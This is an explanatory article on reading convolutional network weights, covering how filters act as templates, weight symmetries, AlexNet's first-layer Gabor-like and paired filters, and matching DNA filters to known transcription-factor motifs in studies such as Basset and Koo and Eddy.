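# Reading Convolutional Network Weights: How Trained Filters Are Linked to the Features They Detect

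## What a convolutional network's weights are and what they can show

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies or otherwise processes data laid out on a grid, such as images, sound and DNA sequences. Its designers choose the sequence of operations. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers those operations use, by adjusting them in small steps until the outputs on example data are good enough. Many of the weights form small square grids, often 3×3 or 7×7, which a researcher can print as pictures. Researchers have tried for years to tell from these pictures, and from calculations on the grids, which input patterns make the network respond. How well this can work depends on what the grids do in the computation.

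### Inside a convolutional layer

A layer takes in a stack of equally sized grids of numbers and puts out another stack. Each grid in a stack is a channel. A colour photograph, for instance, enters as three channels, one each for red, green and blue. For every pair of one input channel and one output channel the layer has a k×k grid of weights, called a kernel, and all the kernels that feed one output channel make up a filter. A first-layer filter for colour images therefore has three kernels, while a filter deeper in the network, where 64 channels may arrive, has 64. (Usage in the literature varies, and many papers call a single kernel a "filter".)

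To compute one output number, the layer places a filter over a small region of the input, a patch. It multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it and adds up all the products, across positions and across channels. Then it adds the bias, a single trained number that belongs to the output channel. In most of the networks discussed here an activation function called ReLU follows, which keeps positive results and turns negative ones into 0. In symbols, close to those that Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, use, the activation of output channel j at position p is

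$$a_j(p)=\max\Big(0,\; b_j+\sum_{i}\sum_{u}K_{ji}(u)\,x_i(p+u)\Big)$$

where i runs over the input channels, u runs over the k×k positions in the kernel, and b is the bias. The layer repeats this at every position with the same weights, so a filter that responds to a pattern in one corner responds to it everywhere.

Summing over channels hides how much each channel contributed to the output. *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example with two input channels in which the first kernel contributes 19 and the second 37, but the output shows only the total, 56.

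Software stores a layer's weights as one four-dimensional array, or tensor, of size output channels × input channels × k × k, as described in *Conv2d*, the documentation page for the convolutional layer in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. A layer that turns 64 channels into 128 with 3×3 kernels has 8,192 kernels and 73,728 weights, plus 128 biases. According to the same page, the operation is strictly a cross-correlation. A mathematical convolution would rotate the kernel by 180 degrees first. Because the layer skips this rotation, the kernel in memory already has the orientation of the pattern it detects.

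### Depthwise and pointwise layers

An ordinary convolution combines neighbouring positions and different channels in a single sum. Some networks do this in two steps. *MobileNets* (2017) describes networks for mobile devices that first use a depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately with its own kernel. A pointwise (1×1) convolution then forms weighted sums of the channels at each position.

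With C input channels, C output channels and k×k kernels, the ordinary layer needs k²C² weights and the depthwise-pointwise pair needs k²C + C² (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025, *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*). That is 36,864 weights against 4,672 for 3×3 kernels and 64 channels, and 451,584 against 13,920 for 7×7 kernels and 96 channels. The ratio of the two counts, k²C/(k² + C), approaches k² as C grows, so a pair with 3×3 kernels can need almost nine times fewer weights. Each weight is used in one multiplication per position, so computation falls by the same ratio. *MobileNetV2* (2018) reports 8 to 9 times less computation, with a small loss of accuracy.

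The split also changes what there is to read. In the ordinary layer with 64 channels, each filter is made up of 64 kernels, for 4,096 in total, whereas the depthwise layer has only 64 kernels, each a complete filter. In ConvNeXt, a 2022 family of image networks with large depthwise kernels, these kernels do all the spatial filtering inside a block, as Lindeberg and colleagues point out, so they are the weights to examine for spatial shape. But *MobileNetV2* describes the pointwise layer as building new features by combining channels, and a picture of a depthwise kernel doesn't show those combinations.

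### Why a filter resembles what it detects

Take a layer with one input channel, zero bias and this kernel:

$$w=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Let 0 stand for dark and 1 for bright. A patch that is bright only in its right-hand column has three rows of (0, 0, 1). Each row contributes 1, so the response is 3. On a uniform patch, the left column cancels the right one and the response is 0, however bright the patch is. The mirrored patch, with rows (1, 0, 0), gives −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The output channel is therefore positive where the image goes from dark to bright, left to right, and 0 at the opposite edge. A bias of −2 would limit the channel to stronger edges. The full-contrast edge would give 3 − 2 = 1, while an edge of half the contrast would give 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0.

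In this case the kernel looks like the edge that it detects, and there is a general reason for that. Write the weights as one list of numbers w and the patch as another list x. The response before bias and ReLU is their dot product:

$$w\cdot x=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta$$

The double bars stand for length (the square root of the sum of squares), and θ is the angle between the two lists. The cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when x is a positive multiple of w. So among patches of equal length, the one proportional to the filter gets the largest response, which is the basic justification for reading a filter as a template. The same holds for a filter with many kernels if we join them into a single list.

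Radar and sonar engineers have relied on the same fact in matched filtering, where they slide a copy of the wanted signal along a noisy recording and look for the peak. Stanković and Mandic (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Demystified*, explain convolutional networks as matched filtering, with the same condition that the candidates have equal energy (length squared). Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying CNNs for Images by Matched Filters*, tried the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They averaged all the training images of each digit, used the ten averages as the kernels of a one-layer network, and chose the digit whose kernel responded most strongly. Without training, the network got 57% of the test digits right. Most of its errors involved the 8, perhaps because the average 8 overlaps so heavily with the other digits. Training from these averages raised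 accuracy to 90%, and training from random starting values reached 89%.

That fairly demonstrates that templates can classify, but in about the most favourable setting possible, since each kernel was as large as the whole image and there was no second layer. Starting from a good template also helped very little once training had run, as the near tie between 90% and 89% shows.

The condition "of equal length" matters too, because a large response can come from a strong input as well as from a good match. The kernel above gives 3 on the clean edge but 15 on a patch with rows (0, 9, 5), which is mostly a bright vertical bar and a worse match (a cosine of 0.34 against 0.71). The middle column of the kernel is all zeros, so changing the middle column of the patch does not affect the response. More generally, a filter with nine weights reduces nine numbers to one, and its response stays the same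 when the patch changes in any of the eight directions perpendicular to the kernel.

The meaning of a negative weight depends on whether the input can be negative. The best possible patch for this kernel, at the length of the clean edge, has rows of about (−0.71, 0, 0.71) and scores 4.24. Such a patch can exist if the input has negative values, as images do after their average brightness is subtracted. If the input cannot go below zero, as in every channel that comes straight out of a ReLU, the clean edge with its score of 3 is already the best patch of its length, and the −1s in the kernel only mark where the input should be dark.

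### Where the template reading stops

In the first layer, the input channels are colours, so it is clear what a weight on "red" refers to. Many trained filters in this layer are Gabor-like, meaning they look like striped patches that fade towards the edges. In the second layer, the input channels are learned. If the kernel from the example were applied to channel 17, the response would rise when channel 17 is more active on the right than on the left. The template argument still holds, but the template is now a pattern of channel activations. Translating it into a pattern in the image requires knowing what channel 17 responds to, which depends on the first layer.

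Some channels have no short description because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns. Dive into Deep Learning also warns against assigning one feature to each channel, because training makes the channels useful jointly. An edge may instead correspond to a direction in the space of all channels, which is a weighted combination of many channels.

The template idea can be extended to a whole network, but the templates can then no longer be found by looking at a single filter's weights. *Mad Max: Affine Spline Insights into Deep Learning* (2018) starts from the fact that a network built of ReLUs and similar parts is linear as long as the same units stay switched on. For any given input, the score for each class is therefore the dot product of that input with a template, plus a constant. A different input can switch on different units and so change the template,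 which means that one has to feed in an image to find the templates that apply to it.

Weights are also hard to interpret because many different sets of them can compute the same function. Multiplying the example kernel and its bias by 10 raises the response to the edge from 3 to 30. If the next layer's weight on this channel is then reduced from 0.2 to 0.02, the contribution remains 0.6. ReLU allows this for any positive factor, since scaling its input up scales its output up equally. One can also reorder a layer's channels, provided that the input channels of the next layer's kernels are reordered to match. Deng and colleagues write out both changes for convolutional layers, with one free scaling factor per hidden channel and 128! orderings, roughly 4 × 10²¹⁵, for a layer with 128 channels. A filter's position in the file therefore has no meaning, and its overall size can't be interpreted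 without looking at the next layer.

Some architectures extend or restrict these freedoms. Batch normalisation is a common step that rescales each channel to a standard spread, measured over a batch of examples. According to the survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, where this step follows a layer, one can multiply a filter by any positive number without adjusting other weights to compensate. Ranking the filters of such a network by raw size is therefore pointless. Residual networks add a block's input to its output, channel by channel, and Deng and colleagues show that any reordering or rescaling of one must therefore also apply to the other.

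The shape of the kernel survives all this. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that shuffling the nine entries inside a kernel produces a different convolution, whereas shuffling whole channels does not change what the network computes. The sign of a filter also survives if a ReLU comes next, because ReLU keeps 3 but turns −3 into 0. With tanh, an older activation function, flipping a filter's sign only flips the sign of the output, so the next layer could undo the change. Zhao and colleagues show that in plain linear layers with no activation function between them, one could replace the hidden units with almost any mixture of themselves. The ReLU therefore gives some reason to treat individual filters as the right units to look at. That reason is weaker for a depthwise kernel if its output goes straight into a pointwise layer, since the pointwise weights can absorb a change of sign.

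Deng and colleagues prove that reordering and positive rescaling are the only smooth transformations (in a technical sense of "smooth") that preserve the function of every network of a given design. Particular networks can have more freedom. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists several examples for fully connected networks. A hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can have any incoming weights, and first-layer weights can change freely in directions in which the input data never vary. By the same reasoning, a clearly patterned filter may have no effect on later layers, and visible noise in a first-layer filter may not affect the network's response to any image it receives. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) found that, where such extra freedom is absent, a network's weights can often be recovered from its behaviour alone, up to order and scale. That work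 also dealt with fully connected networks, but it suggests that weights are far from arbitrary.

Because a kernel's scale is arbitrary, people who compare kernels usually normalise them to length one, and often also subtract each kernel's mean. Lindeberg and colleagues justify ignoring scale and mean by saying that other weights and biases can compensate. This is right for scale in the simple case above, but at best an approximation for the mean. Adding 1 to every weight of the example kernel changes its output from 0 to 9 on a uniform patch of brightness 1, and from 0 to 18 on one of brightness 2, so no single bias can cancel both changes. Centring a kernel therefore discards some information about how the channel responds to overall brightness and keeps the part that looks like a pattern.

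### Reading weights and running the network

Weight-based methods analyze the trained parameters without needing to run the network, while activation-based methods feed inputs through it and record which ones make a channel respond. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and argues for weight-based methods because activation-based explanations inherit the biases of the chosen dataset. The paper studies a transformer version of CLIP, a model that links images with text, but the point also applies to convolutional networks. If the test images contain no dark-to-bright edges, the example channel will appear inactive, although its kernel plainly shows that it would respond to them. However, the weights don't show how often such edges occur in practice or what else in real images activates the channel. The two methods are hard to separate for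 a deep layer anyway, since a researcher who needs to know what channel 17 responds to will often find out by running the network.

The evidence for readings of weights varies considerably in strength. The simplest method is to look at a filter and name what it resembles. In DNA, text and chemical spectra, specialists already know some of the patterns that ought to appear, so they can check a filter against knowledge from outside the network. Statistical surveys and clustering of thousands or millions of kernels establish which shapes are common, but the network may not depend on a common shape. Replacement experiments test that dependence by substituting a few fixed kernels for the learned ones and measuring the accuracy. For deeper layers, case studies trace the connections from channel to channel, and other methods group channels by how strongly they connect, though these groups mean little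 without a comparison with randomised networks. Finally, theorists try to derive the filters' expected form from the data and the training procedure.

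## Looking at first-layer filters

Inspecting weights works best in the first layer, because those weights apply directly to the image (or, in a network for DNA, to the letters of the sequence). Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, noted that researchers had mostly inspected only the first layer for this reason.

### From weights to pictures

A first-layer filter has three weights at each position, one per colour. To display it, a researcher rescales the weights so that 0 becomes mid-grey, then uses the three weights at each position as the red, green and blue values of one pixel. An 11×11 filter becomes an 11×11-pixel colour image. The same method works for the patch layer of a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, because that layer is also a convolution on raw pixels, though its stride (the number of pixels the filter moves at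 each step) is as large as the filter.

Where the three weights are equal, the pixel is a shade of grey, and a filter that is grey throughout responds to brightness but not to colour. If the weights at a position are instead 1 for red, −1 for green and 0 for blue, the pixel looks reddish. A grey input pixel, whose red and green values are equal, then adds nothing to the response, while a pure red one adds 1 and a pure green one subtracts 1. Filters that weight one colour positively and another negatively are called colour-opponent.

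A filter's appearance depends on the scale used to display it. If the software stretches each filter separately to the full range from black to white, a filter with tiny weights shows as much contrast as any other, but on a shared scale it appears as a flat grey square. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), a survey of visualisation methods, interprets such squares as "dead" units that no input activates. A filter that is faint but not flat may still matter, because the overall magnitude of its weights is arbitrary.

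The usual reference shape for striped filters is the Gabor filter, which neuroscientists also use as a model of simple cells, a well-studied type of neuron in the primary visual cortex. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) gives the formula as

$$G(x,y)=A\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/(2\sigma^2)}\,\cos\big(2\pi t/\lambda-\phi\big),\qquad t=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta$$

where x and y are distances from the centre, t is the distance measured along the direction θ, and A sets the contrast. The exponential is a round bump of width σ, which makes the stripes fade. The cosine supplies the stripes. Their wavelength λ is the distance in pixels from one bright stripe to the next, so 1/λ is the spatial frequency. The angle θ is the direction in which the brightness changes, and the stripes run at right angles to it. The phase φ slides the stripes along under the bump.

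With σ = 2.201 and λ = 5.66, one of the settings in that paper, and with θ = 0, φ = 0 and A = 1, the middle row of an 11×11 filter is

0.06, −0.05, −0.39, −0.40, 0.40, 1.00, 0.40, −0.40, −0.39, −0.05, 0.06.

This is a bright vertical bar with a dark bar on either side, and it responds most strongly to a thin bright line. Changing φ to π/2 puts negative weights just left of the centre and positive ones just right of it, giving a softer version of the dark-to-bright edge kernel from the previous section. With φ = π, every sign flips and the filter responds to a dark line instead.

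### AlexNet's 96 filters

The best-known first-layer filters are those of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest and is described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). The contest supplied about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of size 11×11×3 (363 weights each), applied with a stride of 4. The paper calls each whole filter a "kernel". The weights started as small random numbers, so any pattern in the final filters came from training. The filters pictured in the paper show stripes of many orientations and frequencies, along with coloured blobs.

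The network was too big for the memory of one graphics processor, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split it across two, with 48 first-layer filters on each. The filters on one processor were largely insensitive to colour, and those on the other were largely colour-specific. This happened in every run, whatever the random starting weights, although which processor held the colour-specific filters could vary. Krizhevsky and colleagues attribute the split to restricted connections, since each second-layer filter receives only the 48 channels on its own processor.

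The free reordering of channels described in the previous section doesn't extend across AlexNet's two processors, because moving a filter from one to the other would change which second-layer filters receive its output. *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* (2025) describes a similar case in speech recognition. The second layer of its network slides small kernels across neighbouring first-layer channels, and neighbouring first-layer filters ended up tuned to neighbouring sound frequencies. Restricted connections may explain why AlexNet's filters fell into two groups, but not why the groups divided by colour. That division was also judged by eye, without measuring how much each filter depends on colour.

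### Faults found by inspection

Zeiler and Fergus examined AlexNet's filters for faults. Most first-layer filters contained either very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between. For the second layer, they traced a channel's activation on a given image back to the pixels. The resulting pictures showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when sampling is too coarse for the detail in the image. They attributed this to the first layer's stride of 4. In their version, they reduced the first-layer filters to 7×7 and the stride to 2. The new filters looked more distinct, and fewer were dead.

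The redesigned network was also more accurate. Its top-5 error, the share of validation images whose correct class was not among the network's five best guesses, was 16.5%, compared with 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet. Its top-1 error, which counts only the best guess, was 38.4%, compared with 40.5%.

The inspection led to a better network, but it's less clear that the faults in the filters had limited AlexNet's performance. The redesign changed the first layer's filter size and stride together, gave the second layer a stride of 2 as well, and restored connections in layers 3 to 5 that AlexNet lacked because it was split across processors. Halving the first layer's stride alone gives the next layer about four times as many positions, which might help whatever the filters look like. The aliasing diagnosis came from running the network on images, so only half of the evidence for the faults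 comes from the weights.

Zeiler and Fergus inspected the first-layer filters during training and saw a few growing until they dominated the rest, so they capped the size of every filter. They describe this step as crucial.

### Pairs of opposite sign

Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, noticed that AlexNet's first-layer filters tend to come in pairs, each looking like the photographic negative of the other. In terms of the Gabor formula, the phases within a pair differ by about π. To measure this, they scaled every filter to length one and took its lowest dot product with any filter in the layer:

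$$\mu_i=\min_j\; w_i\cdot w_j$$

A value of −1 means that another filter is the exact opposite, and 0 means that even the least similar filter is perpendicular. The lowest of many values tends to be negative by chance (about −0.13 for 96 random filters of 363 weights), so Shang and colleagues made the same calculation for random filters. AlexNet's first-layer values were clearly lower than those of the random filters. The gap narrowed through the later convolutional layers.

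Shang and colleagues suspected that ReLU caused the pairing because it discards negative responses. To detect the opposite edge, the layer needs a second filter with all the signs reversed. They tested the idea with a modified activation function, CReLU, which outputs both max(0, x) and max(0, −x), so that one filter covers both directions. If the explanation was right, the network would no longer need pairs. In a network trained on ImageNet with CReLU in its first four layers, the lowest dot products between filters in those layers matched those of random filters.

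The comparison is not perfectly matched, since the paired filters came from AlexNet and the unpaired ones from a similar network made only of convolutions. Still, few interpretations of filters have evidence this good, because the explanation predicted the effect of a change to the network.

Using CReLU in the first four layers also lowered the all-convolutional network's top-1 error from 41.81% to 39.82%. That version had more weights than the original, but a version with CReLU throughout and half the original number of weights still had an error of 40.93%. Taking the absolute value of each response, which keeps its strength and discards its sign, gave 41.12% when applied to the first four layers and 43.33% when applied to the first nine. Later layers therefore seem to need information about which side of an edge is brighter. The next layer's weights on the two CReLU outputs support this.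 For the first layer's outputs, the average correlation between these weights was 0.37, whereas it would be close to 1 if the next layer treated both outputs alike.

### Similar filters without labels

It is tempting to conclude from AlexNet's striped filters that training on object labels taught the network to look for edges. But such filters also appear when there are no labels at all. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described each image patch I as a sum of learned patterns g, each multiplied by a coefficient c, and adjusted both to make this cost small:

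$$\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i c_i\,g_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\beta\sum_i\log\big(1+(c_i/s)^2\big)$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch. The second is low when the coefficients are sparse, meaning that only a few are far from zero. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms, and s is a scale.

They trained 192 patterns on 16×16 patches from ten photographs of natural scenery. Nearly all the patterns became small, oriented and limited to a band of spatial frequencies, much like Gabor filters. This shape depends on the training images. The same procedure learned isolated pixels from artificial images made of isolated pixels, and gratings from images made of gratings. The shape also depends on the sparseness requirement. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance instead, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch, and it gives the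 same ones for images whose phases have been scrambled.

*Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) compared AlexNet with a related method, independent component analysis. This method searches for filters whose responses to image patches are distributed as differently as possible from a bell curve, for instance close to zero on most patches and very large on a few. When applied to unlabelled ImageNet patches, it finds filters that resemble AlexNet's. Ricci and colleagues also tracked the excess kurtosis of first-layer responses in three convolutional networks during training. This statistic is 0 for a bell curve and positive when extreme values are more common. It rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, the same period in which snapshots of AlexNet show the Gabor shapes forming. The resemblance is again judged by eye, and the shared timing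 doesn't prove a shared cause. Still, these findings and the 1996 result suggest that Gabor-like filters mostly reflect the statistics of photographs, so one probably couldn't tell from them which objects a network had learned to recognise.

The training signal also seems to affect how many filters of each type appear. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) describes an AlexNet trained on ImageNet without labels. The method, DeepCluster, repeatedly sorts the images into groups by the network's output and then trains the network to predict the groups. On raw colour images, most first-layer filters captured only colour, which according to the paper plays little part in recognising objects. When a fixed edge filter first removed the colour and raised the local contrast, the learned filters acted as edge detectors, as expected with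 no colour left to learn. The raw-image result is more informative, because about half the filters in an AlexNet trained with labels on the same kind of input detected patterns without colour, although the two networks also differed in other details.

Filters are also harder to interpret when the training images are small. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares four learning rules and an untrained network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel photographs. The first-layer filters in all five networks looked like colour-opponent patches, with no clear Gabor shapes. A score for how strongly one spatial frequency stands out in a filter averaged 1.99 after ordinary training and 1.73 for random weights, with standard deviations of about 0.5. The untrained filters had colour patches too, although the paper links the patches to training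 on CIFAR-10. Three random weights per pixel will look colourful anyway, so a picture of trained filters is of limited use as evidence unless random filters are shown beside them.

### From appearance to use

Practitioners often take speckled, noisy filters as a sign that training was too short or that the penalty on large weights was too weak. Such filters are a good reason to check a network, but they don't prove a fault, since the noise may not affect the response to real images. Even random filters can preserve useful information. Caron and colleagues cite an experiment in which a classifier trained on the output of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights reached 12% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 0.1% by chance.

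A clean filter may still have no effect on later layers. Finding out requires examining the weights that connect its channel to the next layer, as Shang and colleagues did, or switching the channel off and measuring how much accuracy drops.

There is better evidence about early layers as a whole. Zeiler and Fergus trained simple classifiers on the output of each layer of their network, using Caltech-101, a collection of images of about a hundred kinds of object. The classifiers reached 44.8% accuracy with the first layer's output and 86.2% with the fifth's. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) found in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* that early layers can separate broad groups of classes quite well after only a few passes through the training images. Generic filters can therefore be useful for a specific task, but these results cover the information available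 in whole layers and don't show which filters the network relies on.

A network can also change in important ways while its first-layer filters look much the same. *The Shape of Events* (2026) examines the 64 first-layer filters in several versions of ResNet-34, a common image network, some of which were trained to imitate another network. In the version trained only on the other network's outputs, the filters became noticeably smoother. When training also included a strong ordinary classification objective, the filters stayed close to those of the standard network. The paper argues that the effect of the imitation in this version was spread across the network instead of concentrated in the first layer.

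## Checking filters against known patterns in DNA, text and spectra

There is no list of the filters that a network for photographs should learn, so people who call a filter an edge detector are mostly judging by eye. Researchers can compare DNA filters with the short sequences that proteins bind to, which biologists have measured for many proteins and collected in public databases such as JASPAR and CIS-BP. They can also plant a known pattern in artificial sequences and check whether any filter detects it. Comparisons are looser for text, where they rely on a reader's knowledge of the language, and for chemical spectra, where they rely on the corrections that chemists usually apply to their data.

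### How a filter scores DNA

A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. One-hot coding turns it into four channels, one per letter, with a 1 wherever that letter occurs and a 0 everywhere else. A filter that covers k letters is then a table of 4×k weights, such as this one for k = 3:

| Letter | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
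| G | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Exactly one channel is 1 at each position, so the layer adds up the weights of the letters present. GAT scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and GAC scores 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. The template argument from the first section applies here without an extra condition, because every three-letter window contains three 1s and so has the same vector length.

Biologists scored DNA in this way long before they used neural networks. A transcription factor, a protein that helps to switch genes on or off, recognises a short pattern called a motif, in which some letters are fixed and others can vary. A position weight matrix describes the motif with one number for each letter at each position, usually the logarithm of how much more common the letter is there than in DNA generally. If T fills a position in 80% of known binding sites and makes up 25% of all DNA, the entry for T there is log₂(0.80/0.25)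 ≈ 1.7. A sequence's score is the sum of the entries for its letters, which is the same calculation a filter performs.

A filter's bias sets how closely a sequence must match its motif for the filter to respond. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) describes a network built by hand so that the meaning of every filter is known in advance. Each filter has a weight of 1 for the motif's letter at each of eight positions and a bias of −7, so after ReLU an exact match gives 1 and anything else gives 0. If the bias were −6, the filter would also respond to the 24 sequences that differ from the motif in one letter, but a picture of its weights would look the same.

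The weights are not unique either. Adding 5 to the weights for all four letters at position 2 of the example raises the scores of all 64 sequences by 5, because every sequence has exactly one letter at that position. GAT then scores 11 and GAC scores 9. Lowering the bias by 5 restores the original outputs. A filter that covers 19 letters has 19 such free constants, one for each position. More generally, weights can change freely in any direction in which the input never varies, as long as the bias is adjusted to match.

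This matters when someone reads the table. The second column could just as well be 0 for A and −2 for the other letters, which looks like a filter that penalises C, G and T instead of one that rewards A. Only the differences between letters in the same column have a meaning. Subtracting each column's average gives a standard form, and unlike the centring of an image kernel it loses nothing, provided that the bias makes up for it. (The equivalence can fail at the ends of a sequence if the network pads them with zeros, since a padded position has no letter to receive the constant.)

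### Two ways to get a motif from a filter

The weight-based method converts each column of weights into letter probabilities. *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network* does this with an operation similar to softmax. Softmax raises e to the power of each weight, then divides each result by the column's sum of these results. The network's first-layer filters matched the motifs of several well-known proteins, including CTCF, SOX9, OCT4 and KLF4. Adding a constant to every weight in a column doesn't change the output of an ordinary softmax, so using one removes the ambiguity just described. But the output does depend on the filter's overall size, which is arbitrary in a ReLU network. In the example, softmax gives the preferred letter at each position a probability of 71%, and doubling every weight raises this to 95%.

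Most researchers instead build the motif from the sequences that activate the filter. The review *Genomics enters the deep learning era* credits this method to the developers of two early networks, DeepBind and Basset. They slid each filter along the test sequences, cut out every stretch that matched well enough, and counted how often each letter occurred at each position. DeepBind detected motifs with a single convolutional layer, on sequences of up to 101 letters, according to *Deep learning approaches for noncoding variant prioritization in neurodegenerative diseases*. *Deep Motif Dashboard* (2016) tried the method on deeper networks and found that saliency maps, which mark the letters that most affect the output, recovered motifs better.

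The motif depends on how high a sequence must score to count as a match. Suppose that all 64 three-letter sequences are equally common and the example filter has no bias. With a cutoff of half the maximum score, GAT and the nine sequences that differ from it by one letter pass, and the motif gives G a 70% probability at position 1. With a cutoff of 70% of the maximum, only GAT passes, and the probability is 100%. Published cutoffs vary this much. Basset used half the maximum. *FUN-PROSE*, a network for fungal genes, uses the top 0.5% of activations. *Enhancing the interpretability of transcription factor binding site prediction using attention mechanism* takes the highest activation in each sequence if it is above zero.

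A motif built from activations also includes patterns in the data that don't affect the filter's response. For example, if the filter had a fourth column of zeros and most of the test sequences had an A after GAT, the motif would show that A as its fourth letter.

### What matched in Basset

Kelley, Snoek and Rinn (2016) trained *Basset*, a network with three convolutional layers, to predict from 600 letters of DNA in which of 164 human cell types that stretch is open to proteins. They built motifs for its 300 first-layer filters and compared them with the CIS-BP database using Tomtom, a program that tests whether two motifs are more alike than expected by chance. They found a significant match for 45% of the filters.

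Some of the unmatched filters held parts of known motifs, and others responded to general properties such as runs of A and T. Twelve filters covered overlapping parts and variants of the 19-letter motif of CTCF, a protein that helps organise the genome in three dimensions.

Kelley and colleagues also tested whether the network used its filters. They replaced each filter's output with its average, so that it carried no information, and measured how much the predictions changed. In another test, they inserted known motifs into many sequences, including TGASTCA (S stands for C or G), which the AP-1 group of proteins recognises. The main filter for this motif gave lower scores to a T just before it and an A just after it, and these letters also lowered the network's predictions. For one type of cell, the average predicted probability that the DNA was open was 0.49 with the full preferred pattern,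 0.25 with a T before the motif, and 0.10 with both unfavourable letters. The filter's weights correctly indicated how the whole network would behave, which is much better evidence than a database match.

### Planted motifs

Nobody knows every pattern that a network should find in real DNA, so Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, made their own data. They generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters and planted one to five motifs in each, chosen from the motifs of 12 transcription factors. They trained a network to identify which of the 12 factors' motifs were present. It had 30 first-layer filters, each covering 19 letters, followed by a second convolutional layer and a fully connected layer.

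Koo and Eddy mainly varied max-pooling, a step after a convolutional layer that keeps only the largest activation in each window of neighbouring positions. They expected large windows to make first-layer filters learn whole motifs. Suppose one filter detects GTG and another detects CAC. To distinguish CACGTG from GTGCAC, the next layer needs information about which fragment came first. Pooling over windows of 3 positions usually preserves this information. With windows of 20, both fragments often fall into the same window and their order is lost, so the network can reliably distinguish the two sequences only if single filters detect the whole pattern.

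The results below are averages over five training runs. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a sequence with a given motif above one without it, averaged over the 12 motifs. The last two columns give the share of first-layer filters that Tomtom matched to any motif in JASPAR and to one of the planted motifs.

| Filter width | Pooling window | AUC | Match in JASPAR | Match to a planted motif |
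|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 (none) | 0.972 | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| 19 | 2 | 0.966 | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| 19 | 4 | 0.955 | 45.3% | 12.7% |
| 19 | 10 | 0.964 | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| 19 | 25 | 0.973 | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| 19 | 50 | 0.961 | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| 19 | 100 | 0.958 | 88.7% | 88.0% |
| 9 | 4 | 0.954 | 26.0% | 3.3% |
| 9 | 25 | 0.958 | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.968 | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 50 | 0.648 | 16.0% | 0.0% |

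Networks with almost the same accuracy had very different first layers. The network without pooling classified as well as the one with pooling windows of 25, even though hardly any of its filters held a planted motif and nearly all of the other network's filters did. Filter width mattered much less than pooling, unless the filters were very short. With 3-letter filters and large pooling windows, neither layer could assemble a motif, and accuracy fell sharply. The 9-letter filters held only part of the longer motifs, so a "match" can be a recognisable fragment.

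To check the explanation further, Koo and Eddy kept pooling windows of 2 but narrowed the second-layer filters to a single position, so that they could no longer join neighbouring fragments. Of the first-layer filters, 74.7% then matched planted motifs. In the network without early pooling, 84.7% of the second-layer filters matched whole motifs. When they added another convolutional layer before the first pooling step, the match rates for the first, second and third layers were 0%, 0.6% and 89.1%. A first-layer filter that looks meaningless may therefore be a fragment that a later layer completes.

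A high rate of database matches doesn't by itself show that a network has found the right patterns. With windows of 4, 45.3% of the filters resembled some known motif (the JASPAR column), but only 12.7% resembled one that was in the data. Basset's 45% match rate can't be interpreted the same way, because real DNA contains many more relevant motifs.

Pooling had a similar effect on real DNA, in binding data for the same 12 transcription factors. The share of filters that matched one of their known motifs rose from 2.0% without pooling to 74.7% with windows of 25. This time, however, accuracy fell, with the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare positives, dropping from 0.626 to 0.580. Koo and Eddy suggest that fragments can combine into a larger repertoire of patterns, whereas whole-motif filters limit the network to about one pattern per filter. Consistent with this,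 accuracy rose when they gave the network with large windows more filters.

With artificial data, the share of filters that matched planted motifs fell from 98.0% to 88.7% as the number of filters rose from 30 to 120, probably because some filters found the motifs early and left the rest with little to learn. Some motifs also had more filters than others, although all were designed to be equally important. The number of filters that match a motif is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and the evidence for CTCF's importance in Basset comes from the tests of influence rather than from its twelve filters.

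All these match rates come from motifs that Koo and Eddy built from activations above 70% of each filter's maximum. These motifs show which sequences activate a filter, and motifs built from the raw weights might differ somewhat.

### Designing filters that are easier to read

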